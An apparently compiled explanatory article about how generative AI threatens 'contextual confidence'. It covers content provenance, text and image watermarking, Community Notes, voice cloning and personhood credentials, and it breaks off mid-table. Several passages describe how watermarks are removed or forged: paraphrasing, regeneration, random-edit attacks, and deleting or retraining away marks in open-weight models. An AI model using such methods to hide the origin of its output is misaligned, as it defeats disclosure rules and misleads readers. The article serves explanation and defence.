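# Contextual Confidence: Identifying and Protecting the Context of Communication Against Generative AI

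## What contextual confidence means and how generative AI threatens it

Contextual confidence is a measure of how well people can communicate. It is high when participants can identify the real context of an exchange and keep others from reusing what they say outside that context. Jain, Hitzig and Mishkin (2023) introduced the term in *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI*. They argued that generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request, weakens both abilities, and they sorted sixteen possible remedies by the ability each one restores.

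Shrey Jain worked in Microsoft Research's Special Projects group at the time. Zoë Hitzig belonged to the Harvard Society of Fellows and to OpenAI, where Pamela Mishkin also worked. They posted the paper on 2 November 2023 and revised it in January 2024. Microsoft Research lists *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* only as an arXiv preprint. Researchers still cite it, for example in *IDP-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models protect personal information when one person's data also concerns others.

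Much of the idea of contextual confidence comes from *Plural Publics*, a March 2023 essay by Jain, Siddarth and Weyl. It defined context as background information that is approximately common knowledge. In game theory, common knowledge is something that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on. A shared language is the simplest case. The essay argued that the internet damages context in two ways. People now talk to others with whom they share little, so they cannot tell what to take for granted, and statements spread easily beyond the setting in which someone made them. These problems correspond to the two halves of contextual confidence. The essay proposed a variety of "publics", digital channels whose members are sure of their shared context and sure that the other members are too. It also argued that authoritarian governments can tolerate individual privacy but fear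 groups that coordinate out of the state's sight.

### Context and its two halves

The later paper defines context more plainly, as the "who, why, where, when, and how" of an exchange, excluding the "what", the content of the message. This definition is easier to check item by item, but it drops the requirement that people know what the others know. On a recorded video call, each participant may have noticed the recording and still not know whether anyone else has. Jain and colleagues bring this requirement back late in the paper, when they recommend announcements that make a recording known to everyone at once. They also admit that the line between context and content is too clean. For example, a journalist may trust a statement because she trusts her source, but if the statement turns out to be false, she will doubt what she thought she knew about the source.

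Two people who meet face to face establish most of their context without effort. Each can see who the other is, and both would agree on where and when they met. Letters, telephones and social media remove some of this context, and people have usually found ways to restore it. Cuneiform tablets carried seal impressions that showed who had authorized them. Printers added the publisher, city and date to their books. After some listeners mistook Orson Welles's radio version of *The War of the Worlds* for news of a real invasion, broadcasters inserted disclaimers more often.

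Identifying context lets people convey more in fewer words. Jain and colleagues compare this to a theorem of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. The shortest average encoding of a message X takes about H(X) bits, where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If sender and receiver share a context C, the figure falls to H(X|C), which is never larger than H(X). Jain and colleagues derive nothing from this analogy, but it does show that a receiver who assumes the wrong context will misread a message that was short because it relied on C.

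What people are willing to say depends on how well its context is protected. "Contextual Confidence" contrasts a work email with a personal text. Employees write guardedly on a company system because the employer can read their emails and colleagues can forward them. A text feels safer, so its sender can be frank. Switching from email to text also signals that the matter is sensitive. Speech has a natural protection that emails and texts lack. If Zoë repeats in conversation what Shrey told her, her listener will allow for some inexactness, whereas someone reading an email she forwards from him will assume that he wrote exactly those words.

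### Contextual integrity, context collapse and truthfulness

The second half of the framework is based on an older theory of privacy. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) sought to explain why surveillance in public places can wrong people even when it reveals nothing secret. She argued that information is private when it flows according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. A patient who tells a doctor about an illness therefore loses no privacy. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the contrasting example of an employee whose privacy is violated when co-workers learn the same kind of medical history.

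In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis (2025) explains how to apply the theory of contextual integrity. Five parameters describe every flow of information: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the social rule governing the flow. When a technology is too new to have its own norms, the analyst looks for an older setting that resembles it. For instance, scholars compared search engines with public libraries. A library that passed a reader's borrowing history to outsiders would break its own rules, so a search company that shares search histories looks suspect. The analyst then asks whether the suspect flow still serves general moral and political values or the purposes of the setting. It might if the company shared the history only to put the searcher in touch with relevant experts. *Countering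 Privacy Nihilism* (2025) applies the same kind of test to existing norms, holding that a privacy norm is legitimate only so far as it supports the ends and values of its context.

Diamantis cites several critics who object that two careful analysts can apply this procedure to the same facts and disagree. Diamantis adds that in court this uncertainty would favour the side with more money and experience, usually the corporation, but leaves open whether rival theories would do worse. The objection also applies to contextual confidence. Nissenbaum's theory is used to judge single flows of information, whereas Jain and colleagues judge the whole communication system. They call its contextual confidence high when violations of contextual integrity are unlikely, so judging how high it is requires knowing which flows are violations. In a position paper, *Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied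 to Language Models*, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) also argue that language model researchers have adopted Nissenbaum's theory without its fundamental tenets.

Context collapse happens when separate audiences merge, so that a message reaches people it was not meant for. People speak differently in a job interview, at a bar and at dinner with a partner, and a single social media account makes that hard. Marwick and boyd (2010), in *I tweet honestly, I tweet passionately*, asked Twitter users who they imagined was reading their tweets and received 226 replies from 181 people. Some named friends or fans, some described an ideal reader much like themselves, and some said they wrote only for themselves. Most could not know who actually read their tweets, so they wrote for an imagined audience. The replies came from users who followed the researchers or had been contacted by them, so they illustrate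 ways of coping but don't show how common each one is.

Context collapse also explains why Jain and colleagues reject "information integrity", a policy term for the accuracy and reliability of information. That term assumes one standard of accuracy for everyone. They prefer truthfulness, a speaker's commitment to say only what they believe is true. A newspaper can truthfully report a breaking story on Monday and learn on Tuesday that it was wrong. A person can tell colleagues one set of facts and friends another without deceiving either. Propaganda is not truthful in this sense because it hides who is speaking and why the message reached this reader. Truthfulness is a weak defence, though, against a false rumour that people pass on in good faith. Everyone who forwards it is being truthful, so a reader who knows who they are still has to find out whether the rumour is true.

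### Whether authenticity and privacy depend on each other

Jain and colleagues go further than Nissenbaum by calling authenticity and privacy "two sides of the same coin". They argue that people cannot establish norms for protecting context unless they can authenticate it, and that authenticating context may be useless if they cannot protect it. On the Microsoft Research podcast *Abstracts* (2023), Hitzig called this the paper's main insight and said that questions of authenticity and privacy can no longer be separated.

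A patient can hold a doctor to medical confidentiality only if the person on the screen is a doctor, which illustrates the first half of the argument. The second half is more doubtful, because authenticity can be valuable without any privacy, as in a signed public statement. A digital signature is a cryptographic mark made with a secret key that only the signer holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check which key signed a file and whether the file has changed since. If a central bank signs and publishes its interest rate decision, readers can confirm where it came from, and the bank is happy for anyone to repeat it.

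A defender of the framework could answer that protecting context means more than secrecy. A hostile editor might splice one sentence from the governor's speech into another video, and viewers would have no signature to check. That is a fair reply, but it changes the claim, because the bank needs protection against distortion, which few people would call privacy.

End-to-end encryption scrambles messages so that only the devices at each end can read them. It shuts out the messaging company and eavesdroppers even if the two people chatting don't know each other's names. Some people want that anonymity, and Jain and colleagues grant that it encourages openness on sensitive subjects and shields speakers from retaliation. But encryption doesn't stop the person at the other end from photographing the screen, and that person may work for the employer a whistleblower is writing about. Jain, Siddarth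 and Weyl had already noted that an encrypted meeting is only as private as its members' ability to authenticate one another. People can therefore have privacy from outsiders without identifying each other, but privacy from the person at the other end requires some identification, if only of a role. For example, a caller to a helpline has to know that it is a helpline, but doesn't need to know who picked up.

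The two goals sometimes conflict. Jain and colleagues cite Aadhaar, India's national digital identity system. It lets people prove who they are, but critics fear it as a tool of surveillance because it follows people from one context to another. *Personhood credentials* (2024), a later paper on proving that a real person is behind an account, acknowledges that privacy "may be in tension" with other people's wish to know more about a participant. It proposes disclosing only the context that an interaction requires. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, can help with this. For example, the holder of a digital identity card could prove to a website that she is over 18 without giving her name or date of birth.

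"Inseparable" is therefore too strong. The cases support a narrower rule, that anyone who builds a tool for identifying context should check how it affects people's ability to protect context, and vice versa.

### Eleven threats

Jain and colleagues list five threats to identifying context:

- Impersonating a particular person without consent. A parent takes a call in a child's cloned voice, asking for money.
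- Imitating members of a social or cultural group. After Maori activists found that Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition tool, could translate their language, they feared that outsiders would use it to present a distorted version of their culture.
- Creating mimetic models, which are AI models trained to act as a particular person. A manager sends one to a meeting and does not tell the others.
- Imitating another AI model. A doctor consults what looks like an approved clinical model, but someone linked to a drug company has put a different one in its place to promote a product.
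- Astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. One lobbyist sends a legislator hundreds of letters that seem to come from separate constituents.

Six more concern the protection of context:

- Spreading content in a scalable, automated and targeted way. A propagandist lifts a quotation from its source and works it into hundreds of articles, each for a different kind of reader.
- Failing to represent where content came from. A chatbot blends the work of many writers into one answer and credits none of them.
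- Misrepresenting members of a group. A model repeats stereotypes from its training data, or helps an outsider profit from a community's artistic heritage without its consent.
- Leaking or inferring information about people. A model repeats private details from its training data, or works them out from scattered facts.
- Polluting the "data commons", the shared stock of material online. Machine-written pages end up in the training data of later models, which may then lose their grasp of particular contexts.
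- Training a model for one context without restricting it to that context. A patient gets hold of a diagnostic tool meant for clinicians, misreads the result and never sees a doctor.

*Contextual Confidence* describes some of the threats as older problems made faster and cheaper, and others as different in kind. Of the six threats to protection, it treats mass dissemination and lost origins as continuations of what the internet and earlier predictive software began, and it connects the other four with the generative side of the technology. Lost origins fit awkwardly in the first group, since the paper also describes untraceable recombination as a defining feature of generative AI. The paper does not divide the five threats to identification in the same way, but they are not hard to divide. Swindlers posed as relatives long before voice cloning, for example, while nobody could pass off one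 AI model as another until people had begun to consult such models.

Several of these threats depend on a more general form of reuse, which is training models on what people have posted online. Most people who posted text and pictures over the past two decades did not expect a company to do this, so the authors argue that much of the training data had already left its context before anyone typed a prompt. They also consider low contextual confidence contagious. Once cloned voices are common, for example, a son who really is in trouble may struggle to convince his mother over the phone.

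Older people, whom scammers target disproportionately, and people with little digital experience are more exposed to the harms of generative AI. But the same technology can also restore context to people who lack it. It can explain cultural nuances to a second-language speaker, for instance, or note a speaker's tone in captions for someone who is hard of hearing.

### Sixteen strategies and two conceded limits

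"Contextual Confidence" classifies strategies by whether they identify or protect context, and by whether they rely on containment or mobilization. Containment strategies are reactive and restore context where the norms of the internet have already eroded it. Mobilization strategies are proactive and set norms for settings that generative AI creates. Content provenance is a containment strategy because it counters the long-standing habit of circulating material online without a traceable source. Watermarking is a mobilization strategy because AI output is new enough for labelling to become the custom from the start. Mobilization strategies tend to be less developed, but the paper distinguishes the two types by whether the challenge they address is already widespread or still to come.

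| | Identifying context | Protecting context |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Content provenance (a verifiable record of origin and changes); Community Notes (context that users add to posts on X); centralized digital identities (from a government or company); identity as a social intersection (many people and institutions vouch for someone) | Usage and content policies; rate limits on communication; prompt protection and interface design; deniable and disappearing messages |
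| Mobilization | Watermarking (a hidden pattern in AI output); model verification (proof of which model is running); relational passwords (shared memories or phrases); collusion-resistant digital identities (which discount vouchers from a single circle) | Contextual training (fitting a model to its setting); data verification (proof of what a model learned from); data cooperatives (members bargain jointly over their data); secure data sharing mechanisms |

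This arrangement follows the paper's section headings. The paper's summary table swaps two entries, putting data verification under containment and deniable messages under mobilization. The discussion of each strategy agrees with the headings, so the table is probably wrong. The mistake is easy to make because deniable messages could fit either category. Cryptographers had worked on them for years, but Jain and colleagues expect them to matter more as convincing machine-made content spreads.

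Strategies for identifying context and strategies for protecting it can also overlap, as the paper's one worked example shows. A chief executive wants a mimetic model of herself to answer staff and attend meetings. A reviewer who sees privacy as control over personal data would remove sensitive material, perhaps including whatever made the model useful. A reviewer concerned with information integrity would keep checking the model's answers against what the executive would have said, which would use up the time the model was supposed to save her. Jain and colleagues recommend comprehension tests for employees who use the model, regular proof that it is the genuine one, disclosure of the model in every outgoing message, and deniable messages for off-the-record talk. They classify disclosure as interface design, a strategy for protecting context, although it most plainly tells employees who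 is speaking. The comparison also slightly favors contextual confidence. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that there are other conceptions of privacy than the one they chose, and a reviewer with almost any view of privacy might have asked for disclosure too.

*Contextual Confidence* concedes two limits that affect its whole scheme. One is that context is hard to identify in practice. Establishing the who, why, where, when and how of every exchange may be impossible at scale, and the paper gives little guidance on which of the five matters most in a given field. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, have since made this harder. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent can turn one instruction into actions across several services, so nobody may be able to name the relevant contexts and norms in advance. Whether contextual integrity needs revising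 for such systems remains contested.

The other limit is that the authors tested none of their strategies. On the podcast, Jain called it a policy or framework paper and said that without empirical research on how different people respond, they could not rule out that some strategies would backfire. He gave the example of a verification stamp, which may make a message more credible to some readers but less credible to those who distrust the institution that issued it.

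## Tracing and labelling content

Content provenance, watermarking and Community Notes are three of the strategies for identifying context. They work on the content rather than on the people exchanging it. Jain and colleagues gave each about a page or less in 2023. Companies have since put all three into wide use, and lawmakers in Europe and California now require AI companies to mark what their systems produce.

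### A photograph and its signed history

The leading provenance standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a non-profit body within the Linux Foundation. The standard's records are called Content Credentials. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), they should let people find out who created a file, whether AI was involved and whether anyone edited it later. The core of a credential is the manifest, a digitally signed set of statements about the file.

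Suppose a photojournalist takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports the standard. The camera computes a hash of the picture, a short string of characters that would change if even one pixel did. It puts the hash into a manifest and signs the manifest. An editor then brightens the picture and removes a smudge with a generative tool. Her software leaves the camera's manifest unchanged and adds a second one that points to it. The newspaper's publishing system adds a third when it shrinks the picture for the web.

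| Step | What the new manifest records | Whose key signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Creation of the picture, time, camera model, hash of the original | The camera's |
| Editing software | Opening and editing, use of AI on the smudge, hash of the edited picture, link to the camera's manifest | The software's |
| Publisher | Resizing and publication, hash of the published picture, link to the editor's manifest | The newspaper's |

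The entries use a fixed vocabulary that includes c2pa.created, c2pa.opened and c2pa.edited. C2PA lets software flag AI use on a single action, so the record can show that a person took the photograph and AI edited only the smudge. The reader should see a small icon on the newspaper's page. C2PA recommends that this first level of display also indicate whether the credential is well-formed, valid and trusted. Roughly, well-formed means that software can read the credential, valid means that its signatures and hashes match, and trusted means that the signer is on a list the checking software accepts.

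These checks detect unrecorded changes to the picture. They can't establish that the scene was real, because a camera will also sign a photograph of a screen. Keys and cameras can fail too. In 2025 a photographer used the multiple-exposure mode of a Nikon Z6III to make the camera sign an image it had not taken, and Nikon revoked the certificates it had issued.

A more common problem is that the manifest disappears. Platforms usually re-encode uploaded pictures to save space, and many discard the attached data in the process. A screenshot also lacks the manifest because it is a new file. Anyone who saves the picture of the flooded street from one of these platforms gets it without its history.

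A missing manifest is weak evidence that a photograph is fake, because most genuine photographs never had one and many that did have lost it. Suppose half the pictures in a feed are genuine, 2% of the genuine ones still carry a camera's manifest, and none of the fakes do. A picture with a valid manifest is then certain to be genuine, but one without a manifest has a 49.5% chance of being genuine, compared with 50% before the reader checked.

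In 2025 the Washington Post tested whether platforms preserve and display these records by posting an AI-generated video with Content Credentials on eight of them. None kept the credentials or let users see them, according to a copy of the Post's article in the AI Incident Database. Only YouTube indicated that the video was not real, in a description that users had to click to read and that did not mention AI. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all sit on the steering committee of the coalition behind the standard, so unfamiliarity with it can't explain the result.

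Other tests looked at whether platforms label AI content by any method. In October 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported that Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube had correctly labelled 169 of 516 posts of AI-made images and videos, about a third. A smaller follow-up in March 2026, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, used more than 200 items made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

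Platforms miss some AI-generated content partly because companies write the identifying information in different places. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026), from a standards body for the news industry, noted that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything in the March audit that came from OpenAI's models. Instagram recognized some Meta AI images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed. Meta had marked them with an IPTC metadata field that the other three evidently did not act on. That problem looks fixable, since the information was in the file.

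There are also ways to recover a lost manifest. *Content Credentials* (2025), by America's NSA and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts, describes "durable" credentials, which add a watermark and a fingerprint. The watermark is embedded in the picture and leads back to a stored copy of the manifest. The fingerprint is a summary of the picture's appearance that software can match against a database even after compression. Jain and colleagues point to another approach, Microsoft's Cross-Platform Origin of Content framework, in which the owner lists its genuine posts and accounts on its own website. Stripping a file doesn't destroy that record, but readers have to visit the website to check it.

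Preserving every record would risk exposing people who need anonymity. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker installs editing software that supports C2PA and fills in her name, email and country. Later she captures evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass it to reporters anonymously, but the footage may carry her details with it. The information that identifies the context of her work also makes that context harder to protect. The standard does not require a name in every manifest, so the scenario supports leaving names out by default rather than abandoning provenance.

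### Hidden signals in AI output

A watermark is part of the content, so deleting metadata doesn't remove it. Most explanations of text watermarking start from the method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023). A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each candidate a score. Before each choice, the watermarking software uses the previous token and a secret key to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list, then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens. The model can still choose a red token when no green one fits, but over a long passage green tokens appear more often than they would by chance. The text still reads like ordinary prose because the lists change with every token.

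The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model. It rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, text written without the key should contain about 100 green tokens in every 200, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = √50, or about 7.1. Suppose the detector finds 130. The score is

z = (130 − 100)/√50 ≈ 4.2

Fewer than one ordinary passage in 50,000 would score that high by chance.

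Watermarks are harder to detect in short or edited texts. In a 50-token passage, the same 65% share of green tokens gives z ≈ 2.1, which about one in sixty ordinary passages would reach by chance. If someone rewords the 200-token passage until only 110 tokens are green, z drops to 1.4. Each replaced word affects both its own check and that of the next token, whose green list depended on the original word. The signal is also weak in code and quotations because the model has few alternative tokens to choose from.

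Researchers still use the green list as a baseline for new watermarks. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri et al., 2024) describes a different method, which Google's SynthID uses for text. SynthID draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and runs a knockout tournament between them. A secret key determines each candidate's score in each round, and the model outputs the winner. Watermarked text therefore has unusually high scores on average, which the detector can measure. In one configuration, the method leaves the model's probabilities unchanged when averaged over all possible keys. Google compared user ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked answers across nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found no meaningful difference.

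SynthID also covers images, audio and video, and its use has spread beyond Google. OpenAI runs a public checker that looks for C2PA metadata and SynthID watermarks in images and audio files. Using both makes sense because metadata can hold a detailed history, while the watermark may survive if the metadata is lost. The checker only recognizes material from OpenAI's own tools, so an image with no detected signal could still have come from another company's model. By August 2026 Anthropic was also watermarking text from its models, which Masnick attributes to European rules. He objects that labelling any use of AI treats a non-native speaker polishing her English the same as someone committing fraud.

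Image watermarks often survive compression and modest cropping. Stronger attacks, such as regenerating the image with another model, can remove them, and paraphrasing or translation weakens text watermarks. Zhang and colleagues argued in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) that no watermark can resist every attacker. Their attack requires a way to make small random changes and a way to judge quality. The attacker keeps only the changes that leave the quality intact, and these gradually remove the watermark. This takes effort, so a watermark can still catch people who don't try to remove it. An attacker who learns the pattern can also forge the watermark by adding it to something a person wrote or photographed.

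Published detectors have not done well either. In August 2026, Indicator found detectors for six of thirteen companies and fooled all but one.

### Notes from readers who usually disagree

Provenance and watermarks don't help when a genuine photo has a false caption. For example, a photo of last year's flood can be posted as today's and still carry a valid provenance manifest. Community Notes on X addresses this by letting contributors propose short explanations under a post and rate one another's proposals. A scoring program uses these ratings to decide which notes the public sees.

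A simple majority would let the larger political camp win every dispute. Wojcik and colleagues (2022), who described the system under its earlier name in *Birdwatch*, used this model instead:

predicted rating = μ + i(user) + i(note) + f(user) × f(note)

Here μ is the average rating and i(user) is how generous a rater tends to be. The f terms represent viewpoint, which the program estimates from patterns of agreement, without asking anyone about their politics. The remaining term, i(note), is the helpfulness that shared viewpoint can't explain. The published rule was to show a note once i(note) reached about 0.4.

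Suppose a helpful rating counts as 1, an unhelpful one counts as 0, and μ is 0.5. Raters are equally generous and fall into two camps, with viewpoints of +1 and −1. If both camps rate a note helpful, the equations give i(note) = 0.5 and f(note) = 0, so the note appears. If the +1 camp rates it helpful and the −1 camp rates it unhelpful, i(note) = 0 and f(note) = 0.5, so it stays hidden. It stays hidden even if the +1 camp has 900 raters and the −1 camp has 100, though it would get 90% support in a plain vote. The real program also penalizes large values and has gained further checks over time.

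The rule selects notes for agreement rather than accuracy, so a correct note that one camp refuses to accept will never appear. People could also try to manipulate the ratings by first building a record of agreeing with the other side.

Notes slow the spread of posts once they appear. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter et al., 2025) followed about 40,000 posts on X for which someone had proposed a note. It compared each post that received a note with a composite of similar posts without notes, built to match the post's earlier growth. After a note appeared, reposts fell by about 46% and likes by about 44%. Over a post's whole life, reposts fell by only about 12%. The ratio of these two repost figures suggests that roughly three quarters of reposts happened before the note appeared, though averages only allow a rough estimate. Notes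 also shortened the chains in which one person reposts from another, but didn't narrow the spread.

Jain and colleagues had already flagged slowness as a weakness, citing a 2023 Bloomberg analysis of false posts about the war between Israel and Hamas in which a typical Community Note took about seven hours to appear. In *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, Chuai and colleagues (2024) found no clear reduction in engagement across misleading posts as a whole, and attributed this to the delay. A note can still work well on the post it reaches, even if most misleading posts get no note or get one late.

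Coverage has also been thin for Meta's version, which the company introduced in the United States in 2025. In September 2026, Indicator reported that crowdsourced notes on Instagram covered 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked.

### Marking becomes a legal duty

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can read and detect. It also requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and people who publish deepfakes to label them. These duties took effect on 2 August 2026. A late amendment caused some confusion by postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that it left the transparency duties largely unchanged. The exception, now expired, gave generative systems already on the market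 before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty, as Ropes & Gray's *You talkin' to me?* (2026) explains.

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024, to take effect on 1 January 2026. Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025) reports that an amendment, AB 853, delayed the start to 2 August 2026. On 30 September 2026, the state enacted SB 1000, which rewrote the Act with immediate effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the law used to apply only to systems with more than a million monthly users and now applies to any generative system publicly accessible in California. Providers no longer have to offer users a visible label.

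They do have to embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio where technically feasible. Under SB 1000, the disclosure must identify the provider, the system and its version, the time, and whether the system created or altered the content (CalMatters, 2026). It must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". Text is exempt, so a model that writes emails falls under the European duty but not the Californian one. Each provider must offer a free tool for checking its own system's output, or direct users to someone else's. The tool must not reveal personal information in a file unless the person concerned has expressly agreed, which gives WITNESS's filmmaker some protection. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

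From 1 January 2027, AB 853 requires platforms with more than two million monthly users to look for provenance data in content and show users what they find. It also forbids them to knowingly strip the data where they can technically avoid doing so. The platforms would have struggled to defend the results of the Post's 2025 test if that duty had applied then. The law extends to camera makers on 1 January 2028, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*.

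### Models that nobody controls

All these duties assume that someone can be held responsible for a model's output. Jain and colleagues warned that many of their strategies work only when people reach a model through one central operator, and would be "moot or muted in their effectiveness" if most models were open. They expected usage policies, rate limits and interface design to depend on central access. They expected contextual training, and to some extent watermarking and provenance, to depend on central training. They also feared that compulsory watermarks would push malicious users towards unregulated and more harmful models.

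Open-weight models test this warning. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and run them. Stable Diffusion, an image generator released this way in 2022, included a watermarking step in its code. Fernandez and colleagues pointed out in *The Stable Signature* (2023) that a user could disable it by deleting a single line. They instead adjusted the part of the model that produces the final image, so that every picture carried a mark without a separate step. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu and colleagues (2024) trained language models to produce watermarked text on their own, but found that further training on ordinary text could remove this behaviour. Building the mark into the weights therefore stops casual users from removing it, but not determined ones who can retrain the model.

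California has tried to close the gap by regulating distribution. From 1 January 2027, websites that offer models for download must not knowingly supply systems that lack the required disclosures (Mayer Brown, 2025). The Build's *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, a commentary written before the bill passed, observed that dropping the user threshold would extend this duty from a dozen or so companies' models to almost everyone's. A hobbyist who posts a modified image generator would count as a provider. The commentary's main objection, which still applies to the final text, is that anyone who has the weights can remove the watermark, so no disclosure in an open-weight model is extraordinarily difficult to remove. The statute leaves unclear whether the words "technically feasible" excuse such models or the law makes them very hard to publish.

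Enforcement would also be limited to websites that California can reach. Copies of image generators already on people's computers will go on producing unmarked images, which have no label for a platform's software to read. The audits of platforms probably understate the difficulty, because Indicator's March test used tools from three large companies that have promised to mark their output.

The warning is right about watermarking but too broad for provenance. A camera can sign a genuine photograph even if someone else is running a model that doesn't watermark its output. Community Notes also works the same way wherever a false post came from, although cheap AI-run accounts could be used to manipulate the ratings. Both need platforms to cooperate, but neither requires control of AI models. Signing genuine pictures would help most if readers came to distrust unsigned ones, but then a witness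 whose old phone can't sign photos would struggle to be believed.

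## Verifying people and AI models

A provenance record shows which key signed a file, so it helps only readers who know whose key it is. A phone call or an email to a legislator usually has no such record, so the recipient has to judge who it is from by the voice or the writing. Experiments suggest that people do this badly.

### Cloned voices and machine-written letters

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 American speakers from only two recordings each. They used ElevenLabs, the commercial service that also produced the fake voice of President Biden in a January 2024 robocall telling Democrats not to vote in New Hampshire's primary.

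In one test, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both, without being told that some voices might be artificial. When both clips were real recordings of one person, the median listener answered "same" every time. When one of the two was a clone, the median listener still answered "same" 83% of the time. For real recordings of two people with similar voices, the figure was 11%, so listeners weren't answering "same" to every pair.

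Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and labelled it real or AI-generated. They correctly labelled 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones, which is better than guessing but would be a poor way to screen calls. If ten in every thousand calls used a cloned voice, listeners with these error rates would catch about six of them and wrongly suspect about 323 of the 990 genuine callers.

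The clips averaged about five seconds, and the speakers were strangers. A mother might be better at telling her son's voice from a clone, although she would be listening over a phone line and probably frightened. Later results don't settle how much better people can get. Queen Mary University of London's *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices* describes a study in which clones sounded as realistic as human recordings, while *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) reports that people classified voices significantly better than chance. Both findings can be true, since the listeners in the 2024 experiment also beat chance but were wrong about a third of the time.

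Jain and colleagues' discussion of astroturfing relies on a 2020 field experiment by Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, who describe it in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote letters for and against positions on six issues. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, was trained on these letters and wrote more. Kreps and Kriner then sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators and counted the replies. Reply rates for the human-written and GPT-3 letters differed by only two percentage points overall. The rates were almost identical on gun control and health care, but GPT-3's was about four points lower on policing, taxes and reproductive rights.

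Jain and colleagues summarize this as legislators being unable to tell the difference, but the experiment only measured replies, and an office that answers all its mail will also answer a letter it suspects. At least one legislator noticed something odd about "Rebecca Johnson", who introduced herself as a single father. Still, the letters came from a model far weaker than today's. Looking for duplicate text is also a less reliable way to catch such campaigns now that a language model can word every comment differently. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its internet rules in 2017, it received 21.7 million, and the fakes were easy to spot because only 6% of all the comments were unique.

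### Who vouches for a person

If recipients can't identify a sender by voice or writing style, someone else has to vouch for the sender. A government or company can issue a digital identity, or many people and institutions can each attest to part of the sender's identity.

A single issuer of digital identities is convenient but holds a lot of power. Jain and colleagues point out that India presented enrolment in Aadhaar as optional and then made it a condition of filing taxes. They also mention fears that attackers could break into the database. They object to the governance of Worldcoin, now called World, which issues digital identities to people who let a device called the Orb scan their eyes. A small group controlled much of its decision-making, and Jain and colleagues worried that an issuer operating across borders could undermine privacy rules such as Europe's General Data Protection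 Regulation.

Spreading verification among employers, universities and friends should reduce the power of any single verifier, but the paper's own examples show how easily that power can return. Its most common case of social identity is signing in to one website with an account from another, such as Google, which can close that account. The paper also lists World's ID as both a centralized and a social identity. A person with five attestations may therefore depend on one company for all of them.

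Numbers alone also invite fraud, because ten accomplices can vouch for one another's fake accounts. Jain and colleagues give no formula for the discount that collusion-resistant identities apply to a single circle, but a simple one illustrates the idea. Take the square root of the number of attestations from each circle and add the results:

score = √n₁ + √n₂ + √n₃ + …

Nine attestations from one office give a score of √9 = 3, while one from each of nine unconnected circles gives a total of 9. A fraudster working within a single circle would need 81 attestations to score 9.

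The discount also lowers the scores of honest people. A refugee whose nine friends all live in one shelter scores 3, the same as the fraudster with nine accomplices. To apply the formula, the operator must know who belongs to which circle, and this information about people's relationships can itself leak out of context. Jain and colleagues add that operators who publish the formula show skilled attackers how to beat it. If operators keep it secret, however, the refugee can't find out why the system rejected her.

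Jain and colleagues don't want identity checks everywhere, whoever runs them, because anonymity protects speakers. The US Supreme Court has called anonymous speech "an honorable tradition of advocacy and of dissent". But on an anonymous forum, it's hard to tell a thousand members from one person with a thousand accounts.

### One person, one credential

In August 2024, Steven Adler of OpenAI, Hitzig, Jain and 29 co-authors proposed personhood credentials, which show that the holder is a real person without showing which person. *Personhood credentials* sets two requirements. Each issuer gives a person at most one credential, and the holder has a separate pseudonym at each service. The services and the issuer can't link these pseudonyms, even if they share their records. The proposal assumes that AI systems can't pass as people offline and can't break strong cryptography. Enrolment therefore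 includes an offline step, such as appearing in person or presenting a document that could only be obtained in person.

Suppose Amina enrols at a government office. Her phone generates a long random number, her secret, and the office signs it without seeing it. In one simple design, the phone then computes each pseudonym as

pseudonym = H(secret, name of service)

where H is a one-way function, easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. A zero-knowledge proof assures the service that an approved issuer signed the secret behind the pseudonym. Veritalk and TradeHub are imaginary services from the 2024 paper, a discussion site and a marketplace.

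| What Amina does | What the other side learns | Result |
|---|---|---|
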